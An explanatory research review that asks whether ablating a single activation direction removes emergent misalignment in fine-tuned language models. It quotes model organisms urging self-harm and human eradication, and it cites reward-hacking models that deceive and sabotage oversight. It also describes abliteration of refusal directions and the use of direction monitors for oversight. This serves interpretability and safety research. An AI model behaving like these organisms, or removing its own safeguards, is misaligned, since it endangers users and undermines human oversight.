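# Limits of ablation evidence that a single direction mediates misalignment in language models

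## The claim that one direction mediates misalignment, and how ablation tests it

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears in a language model after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further) on bad data from a narrow domain. Jan Betley and colleagues came across it in 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security hole, and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity.

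In a companion experiment, Betley's team fine-tuned on the same vulnerable code but presented it as material for a security course. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the broad misalignment then largely disappeared. This narrowed down the cause, because the two runs used nearly the same code and differed in the apparent intent behind it.

Other groups have since produced the effect with other data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. Many experiments on open-weight models use three datasets: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Researchers call a deliberately misaligned model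 a model organism. Induced misalignment is the misalignment of a model organism, and the unmodified model is the released model it was made from.

Several teams have looked for the source of the behaviour in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing each word. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different data converge on the same linear representation of general misalignment, which experimenters can use to control the behaviour. In the simplest case, a linear representation is a single direction in the space of activations. If one direction mediates misalignment, the cause of the behaviour acts through that direction, and removing the direction stops the behaviour. Some readers go further and conclude that an ordinary model's good conduct, including its acceptance of human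 oversight, depends on the same direction.

### How researchers count misaligned answers

The usual measure of misalignment comes from Betley's team. Experimenters ask the model open-ended questions many times and pass each answer to a second language model, the judge, which rates the answer's alignment and coherence separately, each from 0 to 100. An answer counts as misaligned if its alignment is below 30 and its coherence is at least 50. A fluent recommendation to rob a bank, with scores of perhaps 5 for alignment and 95 for coherence, would count. A garbled threat with scores of 5 and 20 would not, and neither would a rude reply with an alignment score of 45.

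The coherence floor keeps incoherent answers from being counted as misaligned. As a result, an ablation that garbles the model's answers will also lower the misalignment rate. A lower rate is therefore weak evidence that the ablation removed misalignment unless the experimenter also shows that the answers stayed coherent.

Rates from different papers rarely measure the same thing. Nadaf notes that Betley's team found misaligned answers on 20% of samples over eight selected questions, but on 6% over 48 questions fixed in advance. Thresholds also vary, and *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026) requires a coherence of 70. Wang and colleagues use a stricter grader that counts only malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, so an answer expressing a wish for more power does not count by itself. A judge's scores can also be coarse. Nadaf's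 judge used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so applying a cut-off of 30 mostly counted how often it gave one particular score.

A single misalignment rate also combines different kinds of bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and anti-human sentiment, across eight open-weight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate could have quite different scores on the individual behaviours. Two ablations that each halve the overall rate may therefore have reduced different behaviours.

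### Directions in the residual stream

A transformer, the standard design for a language model, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, which every layer takes as input and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and define it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model often used in this literature, the vector has 5,120 entries and passes through 48 layers.

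No individual entry is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, adjust the model's matrices to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions, which may involve all 5,120 entries. Whatever a layer adds along a direction stays in the stream for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

Most model organisms come from a cheap form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. The method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

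W₀x + BAx

where the rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. A square matrix of width 5,120 has about 26 million entries, while a correction of rank 32, the rank that Haseeb and Tahir use, has about 328,000. Since W₀ never changes, subtracting BA restores the unmodified model exactly.

At rank one, Ax is a single number and B a single column, so the correction can only push that matrix's output back and forth along one fixed vector. Emergent misalignment still occurs under this restriction, as Domingues and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. But the "misalignment direction" extracted from such a model's activations can be almost perpendicular to B. In a 2025 paper by Soligo's group, which Nadaf discusses, the cosine between the rank-one correction and the extracted direction was 0.04, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

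The standard way to extract a direction is to take a difference of means. Haseeb and Tahir took 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned response. They ran the model over every response and averaged the residual-stream vectors at a given layer across the tokens of the answer. Then they subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one and scaled the result to length one:

v = (m − a) / ‖m − a‖

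Here m is the mean activation on misaligned responses, a is the mean on aligned responses, and the double bars denote length. The formula does not separate misalignment from other differences between the two sets of responses. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may also encode content or style, so they use it to trace the behaviour rather than to measure it. Some researchers instead compare the fine-tuned model with the model before fine-tuning, but the resulting direction may also capture any other change fine-tuning made.

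### Removing a direction

Directional ablation sets an activation's coordinate along v to zero. For an activation h, the formula is

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product h·v is the coordinate of h along v. Multiplying it by v gives the part of h that lies along v, and the subtraction removes that part.

Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, with misaligned responses averaging (5, 6) and aligned responses averaging (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector along it is v = (0.6, 0.8). An activation h = (7, 1) has the coordinate 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5 along v. Ablation subtracts 5v, which is (3, 4), and leaves h′ = (4, −3), whose coordinate along v is 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0. Both entries of the vector change, but the coordinate along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is still 5. In a real model with 5,120 dimensions, ablation leaves the coordinates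 along 5,119 perpendicular directions unchanged.

Papers often report ablation alongside steering, which adds a fixed multiple of v to every activation, whatever its coordinate along v. Adding −5v to h = (7, 1) gives the same result as ablation, (4, −3), because its coordinate is 5. But adding −5v to the aligned average (2, 2), whose coordinate is 2.8, lowers the coordinate to −2.2, whereas ablation would set it to zero.

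The example also shows why zero is an odd value to set the coordinate to. The coordinate averages 2.8 for aligned responses and 7.8 for misaligned ones, so ablation moves both to a value typical of neither. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection more generally. Projection removes all the information about a concept that a linear method could read, but the resulting vector is not guaranteed to be meaningful. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, projection produced nonsense.

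Experimenters must also choose where to ablate, and "we removed the direction" may describe ablation at one layer or at every layer and token. If they ablate at only one layer, later layers can write along v again. Ablating at every layer and token removes those later contributions too, but it is a far heavier intervention.

### Where the test comes from

These experiments are based on a study of refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reported that removing one difference-of-means direction stopped chat models from refusing harmful requests, and that adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

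Testing both removal and addition matters because each covers a weakness of the other. Removing v may stop a behaviour by breaking something the behaviour merely relies on. Adding v may produce the behaviour, but perhaps through a process the model never uses on its own. If removal stops the behaviour, addition starts it, and the text stays coherent throughout, both of these explanations become much less plausible.

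Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted eleven directions from different kinds of refusal and non-compliance, such as declining to help with a crime or declining a question that lacks necessary information. The cosine similarity between directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them still raised the refusal rate in much the same way, so steering did not single out one direction. Ablation had more selective effects. Ablating a direction derived from safety refusals made those refusals collapse, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Joad and colleagues therefore present their interventions as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, and do not claim to establish causal mediation.

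### Four claims that need different evidence

"One direction mediates misalignment" can mean any of the following:

1. The direction carries some of the induced misalignment.
2. It is the only carrier.
3. The unmodified model's baseline compliance, its ordinary acceptance of instructions, correction and oversight, depends on it.
4. The same holds in frontier systems, the most capable models that AI companies build.

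To show that a direction carries some induced misalignment, an experimenter has to ablate it in a model organism. The model must then give fewer misaligned answers than it does after a comparable random direction is ablated, without becoming less coherent. Published experiments come close to this modest standard. Nadaf, for instance, removed a small set of directions from an already misaligned model and misalignment fell, while removing a random set of the same size made almost no difference.

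Showing that nothing else carries the misalignment is much harder. Residual misalignment, the misbehaviour left after ablation, would have to fall to the level of the unmodified model on questions broad enough to bring out different kinds of bad conduct. Even that would not be enough, because if the behaviour needs two components at once, removing either one abolishes it, and an experimenter who tried only one would wrongly conclude that it was solely responsible. Removing one component may also change very little if another is sufficient on its own. A persuasive study would therefore search for further directions after the ablation and show that the same direction works in misaligned models trained on other data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a universal direction. It reports that misalignment increased when a direction extracted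 from a model trained on insecure code was ablated in the same base model trained on bad medical advice. According to Nadaf, Soligo's group had itself cautioned in 2025 that the effectiveness of one direction does not rule out a more complex, multi-dimensional representation.

The claim about baseline compliance concerns the unmodified model, so it has to be tested there. Ablating v in an organism shows the effect of removing something that fine-tuning has strengthened. To learn whether ordinary compliance relies on v, one would ablate v in the unmodified model and test whether it still follows instructions, accepts correction and allows itself to be shut down. Adding v to the unmodified model would test only whether a push along v can overturn good behaviour. Wang and colleagues showed that a similar push can do this when they steered the original GPT-4o along a direction linked to toxic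 characters and made it misaligned. Their result doesn't show whether good behaviour relied on that direction beforehand, because a strong enough push can disrupt a process that doesn't normally depend on it.

To extend these findings to frontier systems, researchers would need to run the same interventions on those systems or measure a trend across model sizes that supports extrapolation. Haseeb and Tahir used a model with 3 billion parameters, Nadaf used one with 14 billion, and Li and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion. GPT-4o is the exception, but Wang and colleagues steered it and did not ablate it.

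### Why the answer matters for oversight

If a model's acceptance of oversight depended on one direction, developers could monitor that direction with little compute, because the coordinate h·v is a single number per token. They could also set an alert for when it drifted. Wang and colleagues propose an early-warning system of this general kind. Their toxic-persona feature separated misaligned from aligned models, and its activation sometimes revealed a problem with a training procedure before sampled answers showed any misalignment.

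The same concentration would be a weakness, because a fine-tune that happened to shift one coordinate could undo the model's acceptance of correction, and anyone with access to the weights could do it on purpose. Something similar happened with refusal, where the discovery of a refusal direction showed users of open-weight models how to remove refusals, a practice known as abliteration. If acceptance of correction instead rests on many overlapping mechanisms, no single edit would be so destructive, but a monitor on one direction could miss it if the model stopped accepting correction for some other reason.

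A direction extracted from broadly misaligned answers may be the wrong one to monitor. Wang and colleagues also examined models that had learned reward hacking on real coding tasks, gaming the tests that score their work. Those models showed no broad misalignment, but they deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often.

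## Measuring how much misalignment remains after ablation

To interpret a misalignment rate measured after ablation, a reader needs two more rates from the same questions and the same judge: the organism's rate before ablation and the unmodified model's rate. The fraction removed, F, combines the three:

F = 1 − (ablated rate − unmodified rate) / (misaligned rate − unmodified rate)

Suppose the unmodified model gives misaligned answers 1% of the time, the organism 21% and the ablated organism 6%. Fine-tuning added 20 points and 5 remain after ablation, so F, the share of the added misalignment that ablation removes, is 1 − 5/20 = 75%. F is 100% if ablation returns the organism to the unmodified model's rate, 0% if the organism's rate doesn't change, and negative if it rises.

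Leaving out the unmodified rate doesn't change F when that rate is zero, as it was on every question set that Nadaf used. The omission matters more when the organism is only slightly misaligned. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned a model on insecure code and got misaligned answers 4.75% of the time. According to Nadaf, removing one direction throughout the fine-tuning reduced this to 1.6%. If the unmodified rate was zero, F is 66%. But in another of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, adding a random direction to a model produced about 1.1% misaligned answers. If the unmodified rate were that high, F would be 86%.

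The subtraction also helps when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the true rates are 0% for the unmodified model, 20% for the organism and 5% after ablation, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and misses 10% of misaligned ones. The measured rates are then 2%, 19.6% and 6.4%. F is 1 − 4.4/17.6 = 75%, which matches the true value. Without the subtraction, it would be 67%. This only works if the judge has the same error rates on all three models. If ablation changes the length or tone of the answers, the judge's error rates may change too, and the formula can't correct for that.

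### Ablating a model that is already misaligned

In 2025 Soligo's group extracted a difference-of-means direction at layer 24 of a model organism made from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. According to Nadaf, removing this direction from the activations at every layer cut the misalignment rate from 17% to 0.25%, while removing it at layer 24 alone cut the rate to 4%. If the unmodified model's rate was zero, F is 98.5% for removal at every layer and 76% for removal at one. When the group removed the direction from the fine-tuning weight update rather than from the activations, the rate fell only to 13%, an F of 24%.

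The group then ablated the same direction in model organisms fine-tuned on other data and with other LoRA set-ups. Ablation removed 90% of the misalignment in one case and 78% in another. These are strong results for a direction taken from another model, but 10% and 22% of the misalignment remained. Nadaf warns that secondary summaries of this work often give a figure near 75%, which appears in no version of the paper. That figure may come from the single-layer result.

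### Preventing misalignment from forming and suppressing it afterwards

Nadaf's own experiment used the same base model, but took its directions from the unmodified model before training any organism. The model read each response twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as reckless and once after one that described the writer as cautious. Since the response was the same both times, the difference in activations reflected the description of the writer. Nadaf used these differences to build a subspace of up to four directions at each of three layers (18, 24 and 30).

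Nadaf projected the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning, then switched the projection off and questioned the finished model. The misalignment rate was 27.7% after ordinary fine-tuning (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%), 0.0% after fine-tuning with the projection, and 27.5% when Nadaf instead projected out a random subspace of the same size. With the projection, the rate was zero at each of four checkpoints during training and 0.024% after a second pass through the data, compared with 25.3% without it. The projection also eliminated the narrow bad behaviour that the data was meant to teach, which makes it harder to tell what the projection removed.

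The projection was off during questioning, so the 0.0% reflects what the weights had learned. The model had never become misaligned, so there was no misalignment to suppress. This is a different kind of result from ablating an already misaligned model, even though both use the same projection formula.

Nadaf also ran an ordinary ablation on a model organism that another team had already trained. Projecting the subspace out while the organism answered questions lowered its misalignment rate from 27.9% to 17.7%, while projecting out a random subspace left it at 28.2%. Nadaf reports this as 36.0% of the misalignment removed, with an interval from 16.6% to 51.9%, against −1.6% for the random control. So the subspace that misalignment needed in order to form carried only about a third of its expression afterwards, though the true share could be as low as a sixth or as high as a half.

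Those percentages use the 27.7% rate of Nadaf's own fine-tunes as the baseline, not the 27.9% rate of the organism that received the projection. The choice of baseline barely matters here, but it matters more in an experiment where Nadaf applied the projection to the weight updates instead of the activations. The resulting rate was 26.6%, which Nadaf counts as a 4.2% reduction from 27.7%. The reduction is under 1% when measured against a matching fine-tune without the projection, which had a rate of 26.7%.

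In the last part of the experiment, Nadaf added the leading direction at each of the three layers to the model without fine-tuning it. The size of the added vector is given below as a percentage of the typical activation length at that layer.

| Size of push | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 15% | 0.3% | 100% |
| 20% | 5.6% | 100% |
| 25% | 19.8% | 100% |
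| 30% | 45.4% | 98.1% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Adding the directions at a strength of 30% made the model more misaligned than the fine-tuned organism. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any strength up to 30%. The directions are therefore enough to produce misalignment in this model, although a fine-tuned organism may still rely on other directions.

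The steepness of the rise affects how to interpret any value of F. Reducing the push by a third, from 30% to 20%, lowers the misalignment rate by 88%. An ablation that removes 90% of misaligned answers may therefore have removed much less than 90% of whatever pushes the model towards them. The rest could be too weak to show on ordinary questions but strong enough to show on harder ones.

These results come from a single-author preprint on one model, and Nadaf acknowledges how much of the work remains unchecked. Nadaf recomputed the 27.7% and 0.0% figures from the raw output, but not the 17.7% figure on which the 36.0% depends.

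The complete prevention may also depend on the set-up. In Drake and Eberstadt's insecure-code experiment, about a third of the misalignment formed despite the projection. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, projection throughout training lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, an F of 54%. Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction, while Nadaf removed several from a smaller model. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

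### What remaining misalignment can mean

Nadaf's ablation of the finished organism left about two thirds of its misalignment in place, possibly because the organism also expresses misalignment through other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, showed that such alternatives can exist. They penalised a chosen set of internal features during fine-tuning, which held misalignment down at first, but it came back as training continued, even when they froze every layer above the blocked one. Blocking a larger set of features in that layer lowered misalignment again, so they concluded that other directions in the same layer could support it. Their model could develop these alternatives during further training, but Nadaf's organism had no training after ablation. Their result therefore makes other routes plausible in Nadaf's organism but doesn't show that it uses them.

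The experimenter may also have estimated the direction badly. Suppose misalignment really acts along a unit vector u, and the experimenter ablates v, whose cosine with u is c. If an activation has the coordinate a along u, ablating v subtracts acv. The part of acv that lies along u is ac², so the coordinate that remains is

a(1 − c²)

With a cosine of 0.9, 19% of the coordinate remains after ablation, compared with 36% at 0.8 and 75% at 0.5. Nadaf reports that the directions Soligo's group extracted from different organisms had cosines above 0.8 with each other in all but four layers. Even in the layers above 0.8, ablating a direction extracted from another organism could therefore leave up to about a third of the coordinate. The effect on behaviour could be larger or smaller, since misalignment does not rise in proportion to the coordinate.

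A simple check is to repeat the ablation with a direction taken from the model organism being tested. When Li and colleagues did this with their medical-advice model, misalignment fell, although ablating a direction from an insecure-code model had raised it. Someone who had tried only the insecure-code direction might have concluded that no single direction mattered much in the medical-advice model.

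An ablation may fail to remove even a well-estimated direction if the operation is too weak. Soligo's group used the same direction in both of its main ablations, so the difference between 4% and 0.25% must come from where they applied it. After a single-layer ablation, later layers can restore the direction or compensate for its loss in other ways, which researchers call self-repair. Nadaf projected out the direction at only three of 48 layers, and says the data cannot distinguish a weak operation from misalignment that takes other routes.

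Nadaf also made an organism by steering along a single direction, without fine-tuning, and projecting out the subspace left no misaligned answers in 2,800. The operation is therefore strong enough when misalignment has such a simple source, but a fine-tuned organism is a harder case because its weights are altered in many layers. Soligo's group removed about 76% of the misalignment at one layer, while Nadaf removed 36% at three. Soligo's group took their direction from the organism, while Nadaf's came from descriptions of writers given to the unmodified model. This suggests that the choice of direction explains part of the difference, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different evaluations.

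The judge's errors alone can account for a small residual. Drake and Eberstadt's judge agreed with GPT-4o on 97.8% of 678 answers, which leaves about 15 disagreements. An error rate near 2% hardly matters when a fifth of the answers are misaligned, but it could account for the entire residual when only 1% are misaligned after ablation.

Nadaf's judge scores coarsely, which can also exaggerate the improvement. More than four fifths of its scores for the misaligned fine-tunes were either 20 or 30, and an answer that improves from 20 to 30 is no longer counted as misaligned, although it is still bad. The mean alignment scores suggest a smaller improvement. Projection raised the organism's mean from 35.8 to 49.1, while the unmodified model, with a small random vector added, scored about 95 on the same questions. Projection therefore recovered about 22% of the lost alignment as measured by mean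 score, compared with 36% as measured by the misalignment rate.

### What a zero can hide

A model that gives no misaligned answers in a test may still have a misalignment rate above zero. If its true rate is p, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the answers are independent. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

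p = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean answers the true rate could be as high as 3%. Nadaf's 0.0% rests on 2,100 answers, which would give a bound of 0.14%.

Answers to the same question are not independent, because they share its topic and whatever in it triggers misbehavior. Suppose a model always misbehaves on one question in twenty and never on the others, so that its true rate is 5%. A random sample of eight questions has a 0.95⁸, or 66%, chance of including none of the bad ones. In that case, asking each question 50 times gives 400 clean answers, and the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on the misbehavior rate at 0.75%. Asking the same eight questions another thousand times would lower the bound further without adding any information.

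Nadaf's 2,100 answers came from 83 questions, and 1,200 of them came from eight questions. Counting questions instead of answers gives an upper bound of 3/83, or 3.6%. The right bound is between 0.14% and 3.6%, depending on how closely answers to the same question agree. Even a true rate of 3.6% would mean that the projection prevented 87% of the misalignment. But the model fine-tuned without the projection gave no misaligned answers to 25 of the 83 questions, so those questions could not have shown any improvement.

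Nadaf gives this zero an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%, which is too narrow. The interval comes from repeatedly resampling the 83 questions, and resampling a set of zeros can only produce more zeros. For another model in the same paper, which gave no misaligned answers in 670, Nadaf used a better method that based the interval on the 52 questions behind those answers, and the upper end was 6.9%. The 3/n rule would give 5.8% for 52 questions and 0.4% for 670 answers.

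Rates just above zero can also be imprecise. The 0.25% that Soligo's group reached corresponds to one misaligned answer in 400. If the test had exactly 400 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 0.01% to 1.4%, and accounting for repeated questions would widen it further.

The coherence rule can also lower the misalignment rate, because incoherent answers never count as misaligned. For example, an organism might give 100 coherent answers, 20 of them misaligned. After a damaging ablation, only 40 of its 100 answers are coherent, and 8 of those are misaligned. Misalignment has fallen from 20% to 8% of all answers, so F is 60%, but it is still 20% of coherent answers, which would make F zero.

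In Nadaf's injection experiment, the measured misalignment rate fell as the model stopped giving coherent answers. Increasing the push from 30% to 50% of the typical activation length lowered the rate from 45.4% to 5.4%, but only 4.7% of the answers were still coherent, and 87% of those were misaligned. At 75%, the rate was 0.0% because the model produced no coherent answers. Nadaf's ablation of the finished organism did not cause this loss of coherence, and 98.7% of its answers were coherent.

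### Why rates from different studies cannot be compared

Different ways of counting the same answers can give considerably different misalignment rates. At a push of 30%, Nadaf had 700 answers from the unmodified model. Averaging within each question, then across questions, gave the 45.4% in the table, while counting every answer equally gave 50.4%. Both figures leave out answers about the topic of the training data, because bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice is not evidence of broad misalignment. Including those answers raised the figure to 58.3%.

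The ratio between the injected model's misalignment rate and that of Nadaf's fine-tuned organism also depends on how the rates are calculated. The organism's rate is 27.7% when averaged by question and 23.0% when counted by answer. The injected model is 1.6 times as misaligned as the organism by the first method and 2.2 times by the second.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on whether incoherent answers are counted. Drake and Eberstadt repeated an earlier insecure-code experiment with 400 answers and found that 6.6% of the coherent ones were misaligned. The same misaligned answers made up 4.8% of all 400, so more than a quarter of the answers were incoherent.

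Two misalignment rates can agree by coincidence when they come from different questions and different models. Haseeb and Tahir found misaligned answers 26.8% of the time in their medical-advice organism, very close to Nadaf's 27.7%. But their model was much smaller, they asked 168 questions instead of 83, and they required a higher coherence score. When Nadaf briefly tested a medical-advice organism with 14 billion parameters, the rate was 6.7%. We can't tell from these figures whether the smaller model was really more misaligned.

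Clustering also affects comparisons within a study. Haseeb and Tahir asked each of the 168 questions eight times, giving 1,344 answers per organism. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on the 26.8% would be about 2.4 points. If the eight answers to each question always agreed, it would be 6.7 points. Their financial-advice organism had a rate of 34.5%. That 7.7-point difference looks clear with the smaller margin but much less so with the larger. Since both organisms were asked the same questions, comparing their results question by question would estimate the difference more precisely. The same is true when comparing a model before and after ablation.

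The fraction removed, F, is somewhat safer to compare than a raw rate, but it also depends on the questions. Suppose an organism misbehaves in 40% of its answers about power and 10% of its answers about health, and an ablation eliminates only the misbehaviour about power. On a test with equal numbers of each question, the rate falls from 25% to 5%, so F is 80%. With the same model and ablation, on a test with nine health questions for every question about power, the rate falls from 13% to 9%, so F is 31%.

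The sign of an effect is usually more robust than its size. In Nadaf's injection experiment, the slope relating misalignment to the size of the push was 2.21, 2.56 or 2.97 depending on the counting method, but all three 95% intervals were entirely above zero.

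## Checking that the right direction was removed and nothing else

A fall in the misalignment rate, however precisely measured, doesn't show what the ablation removed. A difference-of-means direction may capture the topic or format of the training data as well as misalignment, and an ablation may disable some other ability that bad behaviour requires.

### Directions from different training data

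The best evidence for a shared direction is that Soligo's group used one model organism's direction to remove most of the misalignment in organisms trained on other data. However, Nadaf points out that every organism in that work was a low-rank fine-tune of the same released model. Li and colleagues suspected that the format of the data also mattered, since the medical, financial and sports datasets all consist of users asking for advice.

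To test this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models, Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on datasets in different formats, some of which had the same content. In one dataset of unpopular tastes, for example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and the assistant answers that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. They then compared the directions they extracted from each fine-tuned model.

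| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
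| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

When both datasets are conversational, the cosines are close to the values above 0.8 that Soligo's group found, so the two groups disagree mainly about code. Rewriting the medical data as code lowers the cosine to 0.46 even though the content is the same. The code versions also produced only about half as much misalignment on average, which left fewer misaligned answers for estimating a direction. Sampling noise is probably not the main cause of the lower cosine, however, because Drake and Eberstadt's estimates had a split-half reliability of about 0.98 with as few as 38 misaligned answers.

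The experiment doesn't compare two organisms that were both trained on code. A high cosine between their directions would suggest that each format has its own misalignment direction, while a low one would suggest that the agreement is specific to conversational data.

Directions from datasets with the same format don't always agree either. In a LessWrong draft, Hunter compared organisms made from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The cosine between the financial and sports directions was 0.746, but the medical direction fell into a separate cluster, although all three datasets contain advice. An independently trained medical organism had a cosine of 0.853 with the original one, so the separation was not just variation between training runs. Hunter tested the directions by steering and did not ablate them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular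 directions for different domains, but its models became misaligned in another way.

Cosines also depend on how they are measured. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and two otherwise unrelated directions can look similar because both have large components along the high-variance ones. Whitening corrects for this by rescaling the space so that activations vary equally in every direction. In Qwen2.5-32B, Drake and Eberstadt found that whitening reduced the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. The whitened cosine was 0.12 for the medical and financial directions and 0.27 for code and medical advice, the closest pair, whereas Li and colleagues found almost no similarity between code and medical advice in Olmo. For comparison, code directions from separately trained models had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with one another.

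Nadaf's extraction method avoids the problem of format because the model reads the same response whether the writer is described as reckless or cautious. Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains and measured how much the subspaces overlapped on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. A shared core captured 89% of the code subspace and 94% of the sports subspace.

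The unmodified model therefore seems to represent reckless writers in much the same way whether they write code or give advice. This is compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, because fine-tuning on insecure code might change a model mostly along other directions. So a direction shared by the medical, financial and sports organisms may not be the one that matters in an organism trained on code.

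### Why ablating the wrong direction can raise misalignment

After their comparison, Li and colleagues ablated directions at layer 32 of the Olmo organism trained on bad medical advice. Removing the organism's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing the insecure-code organism's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%.

The rise is surprising, because the two directions are almost perpendicular and removing one should barely affect the coordinate along the other. But that reasoning fails if the activation has a large coordinate along the direction being removed. Call the medical direction u and the insecure-code direction v, and let c be the cosine between them. If an activation has coordinates a along u and b along v, ablating v changes the coordinate along u to

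a − bc

If a is 5, b is 50 and c is −0.04, the ablation raises the coordinate along u from 5 to 7, pushing the model further towards medical misalignment.

These numbers are invented, but real activations can have large components that hardly vary between inputs. In Gemma-3-27B, another model that Li and colleagues studied, the activations for different prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99. If a direction lies partly along such a common component, setting the coordinate along that direction to zero moves every activation a long way.

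The insecure-code direction might instead carry something that normally restrains the medical organism, or the ablation might have disrupted the model more generally. Li and colleagues report neither a random-direction ablation nor confidence intervals, so their experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Their result is still evidence against a direction that is interchangeable across all training data. Drake and Eberstadt found some support for this in a different model family, where removing a code direction from their medical organism did not reduce its misalignment.

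### One direction or several

An experimenter who looks for one effective direction may find one even if several exist. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this for refusal. Instead of computing a difference of means, it uses optimisation to search for a cone of directions that all control refusal. With perpendicular unit vectors b₁ to b_N, the cone contains every combination

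λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. In two dimensions, this is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. It includes b₁, b₂ and everything between them, such as 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂. The search found cones with up to five dimensions in every model it covered, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Two perpendicular directions can therefore each control refusal, and an experimenter who tests only one of them has no way of noticing the other.

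For misalignment, the existing evidence comes from comparing or removing directions, without a search of this kind. Nadaf prevented misalignment completely by removing a subspace with several dimensions, so the result doesn't show that removing a single direction would have been enough. Finding out how many dimensions were necessary would require removing each one separately, and then all but one. Nadaf also built eight-dimensional cores shared across the four domains, but used them to compare subspaces. Nadaf chose four or eight dimensions as part of the method, not as an estimate of how many the model uses.

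Li and colleagues tested a different prediction. If the cause of misalignment acts through one direction, answers should generally get worse as the activation's coordinate along it rises. They paraphrased eight questions or added random tokens to the end of them, and measured how the organism's answers changed. Across six combinations of organism and perturbation, the correlation between the coordinate along the difference-of-means direction and the badness of the answers ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict bad answers did better in all six cases, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.75. Removing a difference-of-means direction can therefore reduce misalignment even if the coordinate along it poorly predicts which version of a question will produce misaligned answers.

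Several components may also write along the same direction. Haseeb and Tahir looked for them among the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They used three organisms made from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each trained on a different advice dataset. For each of 368 heads, they copied the head's output from the organism into the unmodified model and measured how far this turned the residual stream towards the organism's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three organisms.

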